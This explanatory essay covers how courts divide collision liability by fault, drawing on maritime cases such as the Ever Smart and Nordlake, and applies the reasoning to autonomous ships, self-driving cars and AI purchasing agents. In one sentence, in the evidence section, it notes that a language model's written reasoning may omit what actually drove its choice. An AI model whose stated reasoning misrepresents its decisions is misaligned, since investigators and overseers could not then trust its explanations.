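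The model's main limitation for dividing a loss is that responsibility is all or nothing. If both drivers break the rules, both are responsible, but the model provides no basis for finding one four times as much to blame. It can also leave a collision with nobody clearly responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to miss a stopped vehicle, and the car behind hits the stopped vehicle. The following driver was entitled to assume that the driver ahead would keep a safe distance from anything the following driver couldn't see. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether that driver can be blamed. An American court could assign that driver a share of the loss, as one did with the Coast Guard for its broken light.

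A car that follows the model can still crash because of an event the model's designers chose to exclude. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the model, gives the extreme example of a collision caused by a comet, for which the following car is not responsible. The same method excuses the car when another driver cuts in recklessly. That exclusion is easier to dispute than the comet exclusion, because a court may think that a careful driver should sometimes expect reckless cut-ins.

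Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares only the places where they come to rest. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. Ignoring response time, each needs 50 metres to stop, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car gains 10 metres on the front car in the first two seconds, and will hit it if it started less than 10 metres behind. Koopman and colleagues added an equation for such cases, which arise when the rear car has the better brakes.

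Their other criticisms concern the formula's inputs. Ice, slopes, bends and worn brakes all affect how quickly a car can stop, and the software cannot detect whether the car ahead has better tyres. If the rear car in the table could brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, its minimum distance would double to about 59 metres. But a car programmed for the worst conditions everywhere would be so cautious that few people would want to use it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into narrow sets, each with its own limits. The parties to a lawsuit would then argue less about whether the car kept its distance and more about whether the software chose the right limits for the road that day.

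The model also sets limits for human drivers who have never heard of it. If a driver brakes harder than the limit B because a child runs into the road, then under the model that driver is responsible when the car behind fails to stop. Until a legislature adopts the model's numbers for everyone, a court could treat them as evidence of how carefully the software drove, but would have little reason to hold a human driver to them.

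### What good seamanship leaves uncoded

Good seamanship is harder to reduce to a formula than a following distance. The Collision Regulations don't give figures for how far away a ship must detect others, how much room it must leave them or when it must decide to turn. MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) proposes a new annex that would specify them. Such figures would help developers, but they could not cover everything that good seamanship requires, because a distance that is safe in open water may be impossible to keep in a crowded strait.

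The *Ever Smart* case shows that even a judge's definition can be unstable. One of the ships was waiting for a pilot near a channel entrance, moving at one or two knots in a direction that varied between 81 and 127 degrees. The two lower courts held that the crossing rules did not apply because the ship was not on a "sufficiently defined" course. Neither court gave a figure, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) asked whether three knots or a steadier course would have changed the result. The Supreme Court later overruled both courts, so any developer who had programmed their test would have had to remove it.

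Norton Rose Fulbright also describes a problem with better sensors. Ships follow different rules depending on whether they can see each other by eye. In fog, an infrared camera may pick up a ship whose crew cannot see back. The software must therefore estimate what a human could see and, in fog, follow the rule for restricted visibility even when the camera shows the other ship clearly.

Some developers are more optimistic. A project by Rolls-Royce, Lloyd's Register and others reported that its navigation software's actions were "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour", even when the give-way vessel failed to act, which is the situation the freighter faced. But a developer has to decide in advance what good seamanship requires of every ship that will use the software, whereas a court decides after a particular accident, with an assessor's help. Norton Rose Fulbright expected the human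 standard to apply until there was clear guidance to the contrary.

Numbers in the code can still matter in court. If the developer designed the freighter's software to turn when the ships were two miles apart, but it turned at one mile, the skipper has strong evidence of a failure and doesn't have to prove what good seamanship requires in general.

### Custom and compliance on land

American negligence law gives limited weight to two defences a developer may raise, that its software followed the regulations and that it was as good as anyone else's. The leading decision on industry custom is a shipping case. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter.

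In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugs liable for the loss of barges they were towing because the tugs lacked suitable radios, even though only one tug company generally supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Suitable radios were cheap and fairly reliable. The barges were also unseaworthy, so the tug owner paid half the loss of the barges under the old rule of equal division.

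Under this decision, if every navigation program on the market sends a single alert and then waits, the developer of an AI agent cannot rely on that custom when a repeated alarm would have cost almost nothing. The claimant must still show that the precaution was available and worth its cost, so courts do not have to demand every improvement that an engineer can think of after the accident.

Regulations usually set a minimum standard of conduct. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident, but obeying it is only evidence of care. Federal law expressly provides that complying with car safety standards does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability.

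Compliance is a stronger defence when regulators have deliberately left a choice open. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had wanted to let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. European product law also gives producers a defence when a defect results from obeying a mandatory legal requirement. The IMO's code is currently a poor basis for either argument because it is voluntary and its goals rarely force a developer to choose one design over another.

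### Agents that operate computers

No shared rules apply in the earlier example of an agent that orders far too many goods from a silent seller, so a court could start with the standard expected of a human doing the same job. A competent purchasing clerk would check an unusually large order before placing it, so the agent's failure to check would be a fault.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary standards of care to a simpler program, the airline's chatbot. It had wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for the customer to check one part of the site against another. The decision concerned a small claim and does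 not bind other courts, but it shows how a judge can assess both parties' conduct without special rules for software.

The comparison with a human worker is less useful when no human does the work in the same way. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), an error by a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange then cancelled them. To decide whether the trader who profited had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, Singapore's highest court looked at what the trader's programmer had known. It found no such knowledge and held the exchange liable for cancelling the deals. That reasoning suited a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it would be hard to apply to an AI agent whose developer cannot predict each action.

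There are also written rules for software agents, but none of them does what the Collision Regulations do for ships.

| Possible substitute | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's published rules for the agent | At most, the developer | The developer can weaken them at any time |
| The deployer's instructions and spending limits | The deployer's side | The human counterpart usually cannot see them |
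| A website's terms of use | Those who agreed to them | One side wrote them |
| Robots.txt, a file asking automated programs to avoid certain pages | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives it force | It covers only access to web pages |
| Contract law and computer-misuse law | Everyone within their scope | They leave much ordinary carelessness alone |

A court could use the developer's or deployer's own rules as evidence. If those rules required the agent to ask before spending money and it did not, that is a good reason to find fault. But American courts generally do not treat a firm's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because this would put a firm with strict rules in a worse position than one with none. Under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could also find fault with a firm that left out a spending limit or a confirmation step for large orders, even if its competitors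 left them out too, because these safeguards are cheap and easy to add.

These substitutes mostly measure the AI side's conduct. A standard for the seller is harder to find. In many legal systems, a seller who knows that an order is a mistake may be unable to enforce it, but this rule usually decides whether the contract stands, not how the loss is divided. If the court applies negligence law, it will often find that the seller had no duty to save a stranger from a purely financial loss. The seller's share would then be zero, even though one short message from the seller could have prevented the whole loss.

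## Proving which breaches caused the harm

After listing what each ship did wrong, the judge decides whether each breach contributed to the collision or to the damage. Only breaches that contributed to one or the other count towards the percentages.

### The *X-Press Mahananda* and the *Burgan*

On the morning of 14 June 2019, the container ship *X-Press Mahananda* was heading up a river towards the port of Chattogram in Bangladesh, with a three-knot tide behind it, while the tanker *Burgan* was coming down. Rule 9 of the Collision Regulations requires ships in a narrow channel to keep to the starboard side, but the *Burgan* had been in the middle of the channel or on the port side since leaving its berth. About five minutes before the collision, a Bangladeshi military ship, the *Shakti Sanchar*, entered a sharp bend ahead of the tanker. The *Burgan* called it repeatedly by radio, then turned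 hard to port to avoid it, into the path of the *Mahananda*. The two ships met almost head-on at the edge of the channel, on the *Mahananda*'s side.

In 2025 the English judge Cockerill found that all three ships had done something wrong. The law firm HFW, which acted for the *Mahananda*'s owners, summarised the findings in *Navigating liability in collisions involving multiple ships*. Another firm, Low & Partners, summarised them in *The Owners of the "X-PRESS MAHANADA" v The Owners of the "BURGAN"*.

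| Ship | What it did wrong | Did this cause the collision? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Burgan* | Stayed on the wrong side, kept a poor look-out, did not slow down when the military ship's intentions were unclear, gave no whistle signals | Yes | 65% |
| *Shakti Sanchar* | Did not keep to starboard, kept a poor look-out, failed to communicate by radio or whistle | Yes | 35% |
| *X-Press Mahananda* | Kept an imperfect look-out, did not slow down once the *Burgan* was plainly on the wrong side | No | 0% |

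The *Mahananda*'s crew should have seen the other ships sooner, but an earlier sighting would not have changed what happened between the *Burgan* and the military ship, which put the tanker in the way. The *Mahananda*'s speed of about 11 knots was mostly justified because the ship needed it to steer with the tide behind it. Cockerill held that the failure to slow down at the end did not cause the collision, though it may have made the damage worse.

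That last finding seems slightly inconsistent with English law, under which liability depends on how far a fault contributed to the damage as well as to the collision, according to the case summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries. If the *Mahananda*'s speed increased the damage, the ship should have borne some of the liability. Perhaps the evidence showed only that the speed could have increased the damage, not how much of the damage it caused.

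The owner of the *Shakti Sanchar*, the military ship, was not a party to the lawsuit, so Cockerill could not order it to pay anything. The ship's 35% share of the fault still reduced what the *Mahananda*'s owners could recover from the *Burgan*'s owners. *Case Summaries*, by Glover and Arghyrakis, points out that the *Burgan*'s liability to them was 65%. On a loss of $10 million, the *Mahananda*'s owners would collect $6.5 million from the *Burgan*'s owners and would have to pursue the *Shakti Sanchar*'s owner for the other $3.5 million. If that failed, they would bear that part of the loss themselves, even though they were not at fault.

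Waiting for the court to decide an absent ship's share is also risky. Under Article 7 of the 1910 Collision Convention, a claim normally expires two years after the collision, and Cockerill gave judgment almost six years after this collision.

In the running example, a fault in the navigation software counts as the freighter's own fault, so the skipper loses nothing if the developer stays out of the case. The developer's absence is a more serious problem on land. Where liability is several, a deployer could persuade a court that an absent developer was 35% to blame, and the victim would need a second lawsuit to recover that share.

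### Causes and background

Cockerill counted the absent ship because of an earlier judgment by Teare (2015), in *"Nordlake" (The Owners and/or Demise Charterers of the Vessel) v "Seaeagle"*. The container ship *Nordlake* was leaving Mumbai on the wrong side of the channel in January 2011. It narrowly missed another container ship, the *Seaeagle*, and then hit an Indian warship, the *Vindhyagiri*, which sank the next day. Teare reasoned that if a court ignored the ships outside the lawsuit, the parties to it would pay for more than their own fault.

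The case also shows how a judge separates a cause from background. About 16 minutes before the collision, a different warship had agreed by radio that the *Nordlake* could pass on the wrong side. This agreement broke Rule 9, but Teare gave it no weight. The *Vindhyagiri* was then about four miles away, and the *Nordlake*'s master and pilot later chose to stay on the wrong side even though the correct side was clear.

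Two other ships received a share of the liability although they hit nothing. The *Seaeagle* and the warship *Godavari* both turned to port in the last few minutes, which distracted the *Nordlake*'s bridge crew. Teare found that without the distraction the crew would probably have seen the *Vindhyagiri* a little earlier and "may have avoided a collision". This is looser than a strict "but for" test, which would require that they probably would have avoided it.

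A developer may argue that a setting chosen years before an accident is only background to it, not a cause. The argument is strong if someone later learned of the setting and freely decided to rely on it in dangerous conditions, but weak if the software just applied the setting, because then nobody made a new decision between the developer's choice and the collision.

### Who must prove the connection

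In June 1869, the British sailing ship *Mary Troop* was moving at about one knot through dense fog, about 200 miles from New York Harbor. The law required a sailing ship under way to sound a foghorn. The *Mary Troop*'s crew instead rang a bell, the signal for a ship not under way. The steamer *Pennsylvania* came out of the fog at seven knots and cut the *Mary Troop* in two, and six people drowned.

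The *Mary Troop*'s owners argued that the bell had done no harm, because it was louder than a foghorn and the steamer would have moved in the same way if the crew had blown a horn. Witnesses disagreed about which signal carried further, and the US Supreme Court declined to settle the point in *The Pennsylvania* (1873). It held that a ship that has broken a statutory rule must show that the breach could not have contributed to the collision, and that showing it probably did not is not enough. The owners could not meet this standard, so they bore half the loss. British courts had already blamed the steamer alone for the same collision in a claim by the cargo's owners.

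This doctrine made equal division so harsh for minor breaches. It is less harsh now that American courts divide losses by fault, because an owner who cannot disprove the connection between the breach and the harm may be assigned only a small percentage of the loss.

Article 6 of the 1910 Convention takes the opposite approach and abolishes all legal presumptions of fault. Britain used to deem a ship at fault if it had infringed any of the collision regulations, but the *Maritime Conventions Act 1911* repealed that presumption. The claimant now has to prove that the breach helped cause the collision.

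An American court chose between the two approaches after the *Kariba*, the *Tricolor* and the *Clary* collided in the English Channel. The cargo owners argued that the American rule was compatible with the treaty because it presumes causation, not fault. The CML CMI Database reports that the court rejected this argument because "fault" in the treaty means fault that helped cause the collision. The United States never joined the treaty, but the court applied it because all three ships flew the flags of countries that had. The burden of proof in an American court can therefore depend on the ships' flags.

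Judges may still draw inferences from the facts. In 2025 the cargo ship *Solong* ran at full speed into the side of an anchored tanker. In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, the English court considered that, other things being equal, the most likely explanation was that the ship was "unaware of the risk ahead". Unlike a legal presumption, which obliges the judge to reach a conclusion, an inference is optional and gives way to better evidence.

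Suppose an autonomous ship's software does everything properly except that it omits the five short whistle blasts required by Rule 34. Engineers add the blasts to a simulation and run the encounter 1,000 times. The other crew reacts in time in 300 runs, and the ships collide in the other 700. If the court trusts the simulation, the two rules lead to different results:

- **Under the Convention**, the claimant fails, because the blasts probably would not have prevented the collision. The breach drops out.
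- **Under *The Pennsylvania***, the shipowner fails, because the blasts could have prevented it. The ship carries some share of the fault.

If the ships collided in all 1,000 runs, perhaps because the other crew was out of earshot, the owner might satisfy even the American rule.

The American rule is likely to be harder on software than on people, because a computer may log every signal it failed to give, while a human officer's omissions often leave no trace. But it covers only breaches of statutory safety rules. It would not apply to an autonomous ship that failed to keep to a turning distance its developer chose, or to a purchasing program that exceeded its deployer's spending limit.

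Sometimes a court can tell that the software failed but not what went wrong inside it. The maritime lawyers in the CMI group considered an unidentified programming error and saw no reason not to apply Article 4, which divides liability equally when a court cannot establish the degrees of fault. But the claimant must first show that the error contributed to the collision. If the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss under Article 2.

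### Mistakes in an emergency that someone else created

Courts make allowances for people who respond badly to a danger that another party created. Under *The Bywell Castle*, an English decision of 1879, a ship put in extreme danger by another ship's wrong manoeuvres is not to blame merely because its crew lacked perfect skill and presence of mind. But in *Denver Maritime Limited v Belpareil AS*, Baker (2024) quotes Lord Pearce's explanation that the outcome can range from a complete excuse to full responsibility, depending largely on how much opportunity there was to avoid the accident.

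With its engine failing, the *Belpareil* dragged its anchor towards the *Kiran Australia* in an anchorage off Chattogram. The two ships manoeuvred around each other for about 40 minutes before they collided. Baker found both ships at fault but put 70% of the liability on the *Belpareil*.

A party that helped create the emergency has a much weaker claim to the allowance. The *Burgan*'s owners said their ship faced an impossible choice between hitting the military ship and turning into oncoming traffic. But the *Burgan* would not have faced that choice if it had moved to the correct side of the river, which it had ample opportunity to do.

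The allowance suits software less well than people. It exists partly because frightened people make poor decisions and partly because they have little time to think. Software does not panic, and its developer can work out the response months in advance. A give-way vessel that fails to give way is one of the most predictable emergencies at sea. Some allowance still makes sense, since a large ship takes time to turn however fast its software responds, and sensors may give an unclear picture. A remote supervisor who receives an alert with ten seconds left has a better claim to the allowance than the developer who set the software to alert them that late.

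### Showing what would have happened otherwise

Ships now leave good evidence of their movements. A *voyage data recorder* stores a ship's position, speed, heading and the voices on its bridge. Many ships also broadcast their position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In the *Nordlake* case, the parties combined a voyage data recorder with electronic chart data, engine records and a video of the port's radar. They agreed on how both container ships had moved, and Teare thought witnesses could add little. He suggested such devices might be the reason so few collision cases now reach trial.

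Recorded tracks can also correct a misleading view from the bridge. The *Mahananda* had to point well to port in the bend because the current was pushing it towards the bank. It appeared to be cutting across the channel, but Deneys notes in *Case law summary* that radar and AIS would have shown it following the channel.

A ship's track shows only what happened, but a "but for" finding requires working out what would have happened without the breach. The calculation is fairly simple if only one ship's movement has to change, as when the judge in the *Kiveli* case worked out how far apart the ships would have passed if the *Kiveli* had held its course.

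Causation is harder to prove when it depends on how another person would have reacted. The *Kiran Australia*'s owners argued that if the *Belpareil* had promptly reported its engine trouble, their ship would have raised its anchor and kept clear. The judge, Baker, asked the nautical assessors how a competent master would have responded to such a warning. He agreed with the owners' barrister that what a master should have done is relevant to what this master would probably have done.

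AI agents can provide evidence that no human officer can, but each kind has a different weakness.

| Evidence | What it can show | Weakness for a "but for" finding |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of sensor data, alerts and commands | What the software detected and did, and when | They do not cover the alternative |
| Replay of the recorded data through the same software | Whether the software would have decided differently with one setting or input changed | The recording stops matching events once the agent acts differently |
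| Full simulation of the encounter | How the encounter would probably have ended | The result depends on assumptions about the other party |
| Explanations of a model's decision | Which input or component may have led to the choice | They concern the actual choice, and may be wrong |

Logs are the most reliable of these and the best starting point, but they rarely settle causation alone. Replay adds a controlled test. If the developer changes only the distance at which the software turns, and the software then turns two minutes earlier, the setting explains the delay. A full simulation must also model how the ships would then have moved and how the other crew would have behaved, so engineers should run it with several plausible reactions. A court can rely on the result with more confidence if the ships pass safely in nearly all of the runs.

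The CMI participants agreed that, to work out each side's share, investigators would need AI systems that can explain their decisions. Explanations help investigators find a defect and judge how serious it was. They are the weakest evidence on causation, because knowing why the software waited to turn does not establish that an earlier turn would have prevented the accident. A language model's written reasoning may also omit what actually led to its choice.

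Replay may work best for agents that operate computers. In the earlier example, an agent orders far too many goods and the seller says nothing. An engineer could restore the agent to the moment before the order became final, add a message from the seller asking if the quantity is correct, and run it 100 times. If the agent cancels the order in 95 runs, the seller's silence was very probably a cause of the loss. Nobody can repeat a human buyer's decision like this. The test requires the same version of the model and the same instructions, so the developer has to keep both.

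The party that holds the best evidence may have the most to lose by disclosing it. In an English case summarised by Glover and Arghyrakis, the *Christos Theo* ran aground after a near miss with the *Aliki*. The *Aliki*'s owners suspected that the *Christos Theo*'s engine had failed, but the *Christos Theo*'s owners said their searches had found no relevant records. The court held that this "defies belief", ordered further searches and made them pay £70,000 towards the costs. Courts will need similar powers over an AI agent's logs, and European product law also contains disclosure duties.

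### Two accidents on the road

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over because its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A court should separate these events before setting percentages. The Cruise car had nothing to do with the first impact. The human driver was clearly a cause of the second, and Cruise's side would share the fault only if its car should have slowed or stopped sooner. The allowance for emergencies is strongest for this second impact. It is much weaker for the dragging, because the car had already stopped and would have done no further harm by staying still. The human driver is also a "but for" cause of the dragging, since the pedestrian would otherwise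 not have been under the car. Any injuries that doctors can trace to the first impact alone should not count against Cruise.

The accident also shows why logs need to be checked against other evidence. The software mistook the crash for a side collision and the log accurately recorded that mistake, so it took video to show what had happened. Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

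In the second accident, the data are evidence against the human driver. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using the car's automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that the system was engaged. But data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour in a 30 mile-per-hour zone.

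Tesla had access to such data well before the public did. Three days after the crash, its head of AI posted that the car had reached 73 miles per hour and that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The investigators' report came more than three weeks later and supported the post's main point.

The data are strong evidence that the driver caused the crash by pressing the pedal, since the car would almost certainly not have reached that speed otherwise. Fortune (2026) took the findings to suggest that the software was not to blame. The investigators did not say this in their preliminary report, because they had not yet determined the probable cause. If the driver had passed out, he would be less to blame, but his pressing the pedal would still be a cause of the crash.

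The override also leaves open whether a different design would have prevented the death. The victim's family has sued both Tesla and the driver, alleging that the driver-assistance system was defective, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. The family might argue that the car should have detected an unconscious driver or refused full acceleration towards a house, but they would have to show that such a feature would probably have worked in time. A physical test could help. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash in Texas, NTSB (2021) took a similar car to the site to test which driver-assistance functions could operate there.

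### The freighter and the fishing vessel

In the running example, the skipper's failure to give way clearly caused the collision. The freighter was holding its course and speed, so the fishing vessel could have passed safely by giving way in time.

Engineers can replay the approach with the freighter turning earlier. If the ships pass safely when the freighter turns as early as a competent officer would have, the delay was a cause. Doubt about how the skipper would have reacted matters less than usual here, because the skipper was taking no action anyway. The skipper would go too far by arguing simply that a crew on board would have prevented the collision. The CMI participants thought that comparing an uncrewed ship with a crewed one fits badly with the Convention, because it could make an owner liable without any finding of fault. The court has to change only the freighter's faulty conduct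 in the comparison and keep the ship uncrewed.

The missed alert is harder to assess. Logs can show when the alert appeared and how long the freighter needed to turn clear, but not what the supervisor would have done. A court could follow the reasoning in Baker and start from how a competent supervisor would have responded. If nobody could have acted in time, the supervisor's lapse did not cause the harm, and the complaint is instead that the software raised the alert too late.

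The example assumes there was enough time for either an earlier turn by the software or a prompt response by the supervisor to prevent the collision. Each failure is therefore a cause, and neither the developer nor the operator can avoid liability by blaming the other's failure.

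## Weighing the faults and setting the percentages

After finding that both ships' faults helped cause the harm, a judge must assign each ship a percentage of the blame. British law sets no formula, and the judge must consider all the circumstances. English judges follow a method that owes much to Sir Henry Brandon, who gained his experience when the Admiralty Court heard a collision case almost every week. Teare (2022) explained the method in detail when he divided the loss between the *Alexandra 1* and the *Ever Smart*.

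### Causative potency and blameworthiness

The judge compares the ships' faults in two respects. *Causative potency* is how much a fault contributed to the accident and the damage. *Blameworthiness* is how seriously the fault departed from proper conduct. The two can differ widely, since an understandable mistake may sink a ship.

Brandon drew five guidelines from his cases:

1. The nature and quality of a ship's faults matter more than their number.
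2. It is usually a serious fault to break a rule that the Collision Regulations lay down for a defined situation, such as the rule on narrow channels.
3. Causative potency covers both a fault's contribution to the fact that the ships collided and its contribution to the resulting damage.
4. A ship that creates a danger is usually more at fault than one that then reacts badly to it.
5. A deliberate fault may be more blameworthy than a mere omission.

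CMI reports that Bryan relied on the same guidelines in the *Kiveli* case. They are generalisations, and a judge may depart from them. Lord Pearce recognised that the fourth guideline may not hold if the original fault was slight and the failure to avoid its consequences was gross.

Blameworthiness is the harder of the two to apply to software, which cannot be lazy or reckless, so the court has to look at the people who built and ran it. In the *Nordlake* case, the ship on the wrong side of the channel bore 60% of the liability, and Mondaq's *Nordlake/Seaeagle collision case leads to rare decision* notes that it was there in deliberate breach of the rule. A developer who programs a ship to turn late to save fuel, knowing the risk, has made a similar choice. If the developer tested carefully and missed the late turn, they are much less to blame, although the ship's track would be the same.

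The guidelines can also conflict. In the earlier example of an agent that orders far too many goods, the agent creates the danger, so the fourth guideline favours the seller. But the seller notices the mistake and deliberately says nothing. If the law gives the seller a duty to speak, the seller could deserve the larger share of the liability.

### From a comparison to a number

When one ship is clearly more at fault, judges often ask how many times more. If its fault is *r* times the other's, its share of the liability is *r* ÷ (*r* + 1).

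| How many times as much at fault | Split |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50:50 |
| 1.5 | 60:40 |
| 2 | 67:33 |
| 3 | 75:25 |
| 4 | 80:20 |
| 5 | 83:17 |

The steps between shares get smaller towards the bottom of the table. Going from equal fault to one party being twice as much at fault shifts 17% of the combined loss, while going from four times to five shifts only about 3%. The parties therefore have the most at stake in arguing over relative fault when their faults are similar in size.

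Dividing fault among three ships needs more care. The tankers *Abadesa* and *Miraflores* collided in the river Scheldt, and burning oil spread across the water. A third tanker, the *George Livanos*, was following the *Miraflores* and ran aground, partly because its crew had been slow to recognise the danger. The trial judge treated the two colliding ships as one unit, found the *George Livanos* as much to blame as that unit, and gave it 50% of the liability for its own grounding.

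The House of Lords rejected this approach, according to CMI's *Miraflores Owners v George Livanos Owners*. The statute refers to the degree in which each vessel was at fault, so the judge had to compare each ship's fault with that of each of the others.

| Ship | Trial judge | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| *Abadesa* | 33.3% | 40% |
| *Miraflores* | 16.7% | 20% |
| *George Livanos* | 50% | 40% |

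The trial judge's figures made the *George Livanos* one and a half times as much to blame as the *Abadesa*, although he had not compared those two ships directly. The Lords did compare them and found them equally at fault. They also compared only the faults that led to the grounding. The earlier collision was a separate loss, for which the *Abadesa* bore two thirds and the *Miraflores* one third.

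A court could easily make the same mistake with AI. If a self-driving car injures a careless cyclist, the court might compare the cyclist with "the AI side" and split liability equally, without asking whether the cyclist was more careless than the developer or than the car's owner. Where the law gives each of them a separate share, the court should weigh each party's fault individually.

### When nobody can measure the fault

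A judge who cannot establish degrees of fault must still divide liability equally, so a party needs evidence to obtain a different split. In a 1915 case, Lord Sumner warned that conjecture or sympathy for one of the wrongdoers was not enough.

A Singapore court used this fallback in 2018, according to Legal Wires' *MT "ARCTIC BRIDGE" TANKSCHIFFAHRTSGESELLSCHAFT mbH & CO. KG & Anor v Owner*. During a squall in a crowded anchorage, the *Tian E Zuo* dragged its anchor and hit another ship. More than an hour later, the *Arctic Bridge*'s anchor gear caught the *Tian E Zuo*'s and towed the *Tian E Zuo* along, which led to further collisions. The court found serious faults on both ships but could not tell how much each was to blame. It treated reconstructions based on the ships' recorded data only as possible accounts of what happened.

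Equal division could reward an AI company for losing evidence. If a ship was 80% at fault but its logs disappeared and the court divided the loss equally, its operator would save 30% of the combined loss. A court can reduce this incentive by drawing an inference against a party that should have kept the missing records. It should divide the loss equally only when the remaining evidence, including such inferences, does not show that either side was more at fault.

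### The *Alexandra 1* and the *Ever Smart*

The *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1* collided at night on 11 February 2015, just outside the dredged channel that leads to Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. The *Ever Smart*, a loaded container ship, was leaving the port. The *Alexandra 1*, a very large oil tanker, was waiting outside for a pilot, who was still on board the *Ever Smart*.

| Minutes before the collision | Event |
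|---|---|
| 23 | The ships come into sight of each other. The bearing between them hardly changes from now on. |
| 14 | The *Alexandra 1*'s master overhears a tug talking to port control and thinks it is the *Ever Smart*. He concludes that the container ship will turn to port when it leaves the channel. This makes no sense to him, but he does not check. |
| 10 | The *Ever Smart* is slightly on the wrong side of the channel. |
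| 6 | The pilot has left the *Ever Smart* after warning its master about a ship to port. The master stops keeping a look-out. |
| 5 to 4 | The *Alexandra 1* should turn to starboard to line up with the channel. It does not, because its master still expects the *Ever Smart* to turn to port. |
| 4 to 3½ | The *Ever Smart* increases its engines to full ahead and then to full sea speed. |
| 2 | The *Alexandra 1* puts its engines full astern. |
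| ½ | Port control and the pilot tell the *Ever Smart* to turn hard to starboard. It does so too late. |

At impact the *Ever Smart* was making 12.4 knots and the *Alexandra 1* 2.4 knots.

In *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* (2017), the High Court judge Teare held that the *Ever Smart* had broken the narrow channel rule. He thought that the crossing rule did not apply, so he judged the *Alexandra 1* by the standard of good seamanship. He found that both ships had kept a poor look-out, but the *Alexandra 1*'s master had watched the other ship closely and misunderstood a radio call, while the *Ever Smart*'s master had stopped looking. Neither ship had done markedly more to cause the collision, but the *Ever Smart*'s speed had contributed far more to the damage.

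Teare then reasoned that a 3:1 ratio of fault would understate the difference between the ships, while anything above 4:1 would not account for how easily the *Alexandra 1*'s master could have corrected his mistake by radio. He settled on 4:1, or 80:20.

He did not count the *Alexandra 1*'s failure to turn as an additional fault, because it resulted from the misunderstood radio call. Courts will often need to do the same with software. A program that misjudges another ship's course may raise its alert late, turn late and omit its whistle signals, and its log will record each failure separately. If one error caused all three failures, the court should weigh that error once, along with its consequences.

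In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the crossing rule did apply, which made the *Alexandra 1* the give-way vessel. The percentages therefore had to go back to the High Court, but the justices observed that the percentages would not necessarily change.

The ships' movements were the same as before, but the *Alexandra 1* was now also at fault for not making a substantial turn to starboard by about 13 minutes before the collision. The *Ever Smart*'s owners argued that the *Alexandra 1* must now bear most of the blame. They cited six crossing cases from 1994 to 2011 in which the stand-on vessel's share had ranged from 20% to 40%. The other side cited *The Savina* in reply, in which the stand-on vessel bore 60%.

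Teare started with causative potency. The *Alexandra 1* had contributed more to the collision itself, because its breach came first and allowed the ships to get close, but the *Ever Smart* had contributed more to the damage because of its speed. He considered the gap between their contributions larger for the damage than for the collision, so the *Ever Smart*'s faults had the greater causative potency overall.

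He also found the *Ever Smart* much more blameworthy. It had no excuse for not keeping a look-out. When port control called 30 seconds before the impact, its master replied "Good morning". The *Alexandra 1* had a partial excuse, because port control had told it to come there for the pilot and it was barely moving. The *Ever Smart*'s crew also knew, or should have known, that it was waiting. These facts made the *Alexandra 1*'s breach less serious and the collision easier for the *Ever Smart* to avoid.

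Teare also thought it would be unprincipled to reduce the blame of the *Alexandra 1*'s master for misreading a rule just because Teare himself and the Court of Appeal had misread it too. A software developer who had relied on a published judgment would have a better excuse than the master, who had made his own mistake, but could not count on a smaller share of liability if a higher court later overruled that judgment.

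Teare thought the *Ever Smart* was more than twice as much at fault as the *Alexandra 1*, but less than four times. A finding of four times would have repeated the 2017 result and given no weight to the *Alexandra 1*'s breach of the crossing rule. He admitted that "my mind has wavered" between 75:25 and 70:30, and chose 70:30, which makes the *Ever Smart* about 2.3 times as much at fault.

The *Alexandra 1*'s recoverable loss was $9,308,594.71 and the *Ever Smart*'s was $2,531,373.71. Each side owes its percentage of the other's loss, and the side that owes more pays the difference.

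| Split | *Ever Smart* owes | *Alexandra 1* owes | Net payment to *Alexandra 1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | $7.45 million | $0.51 million | $6.94 million |
| 75:25 | $6.98 million | $0.63 million | $6.35 million |
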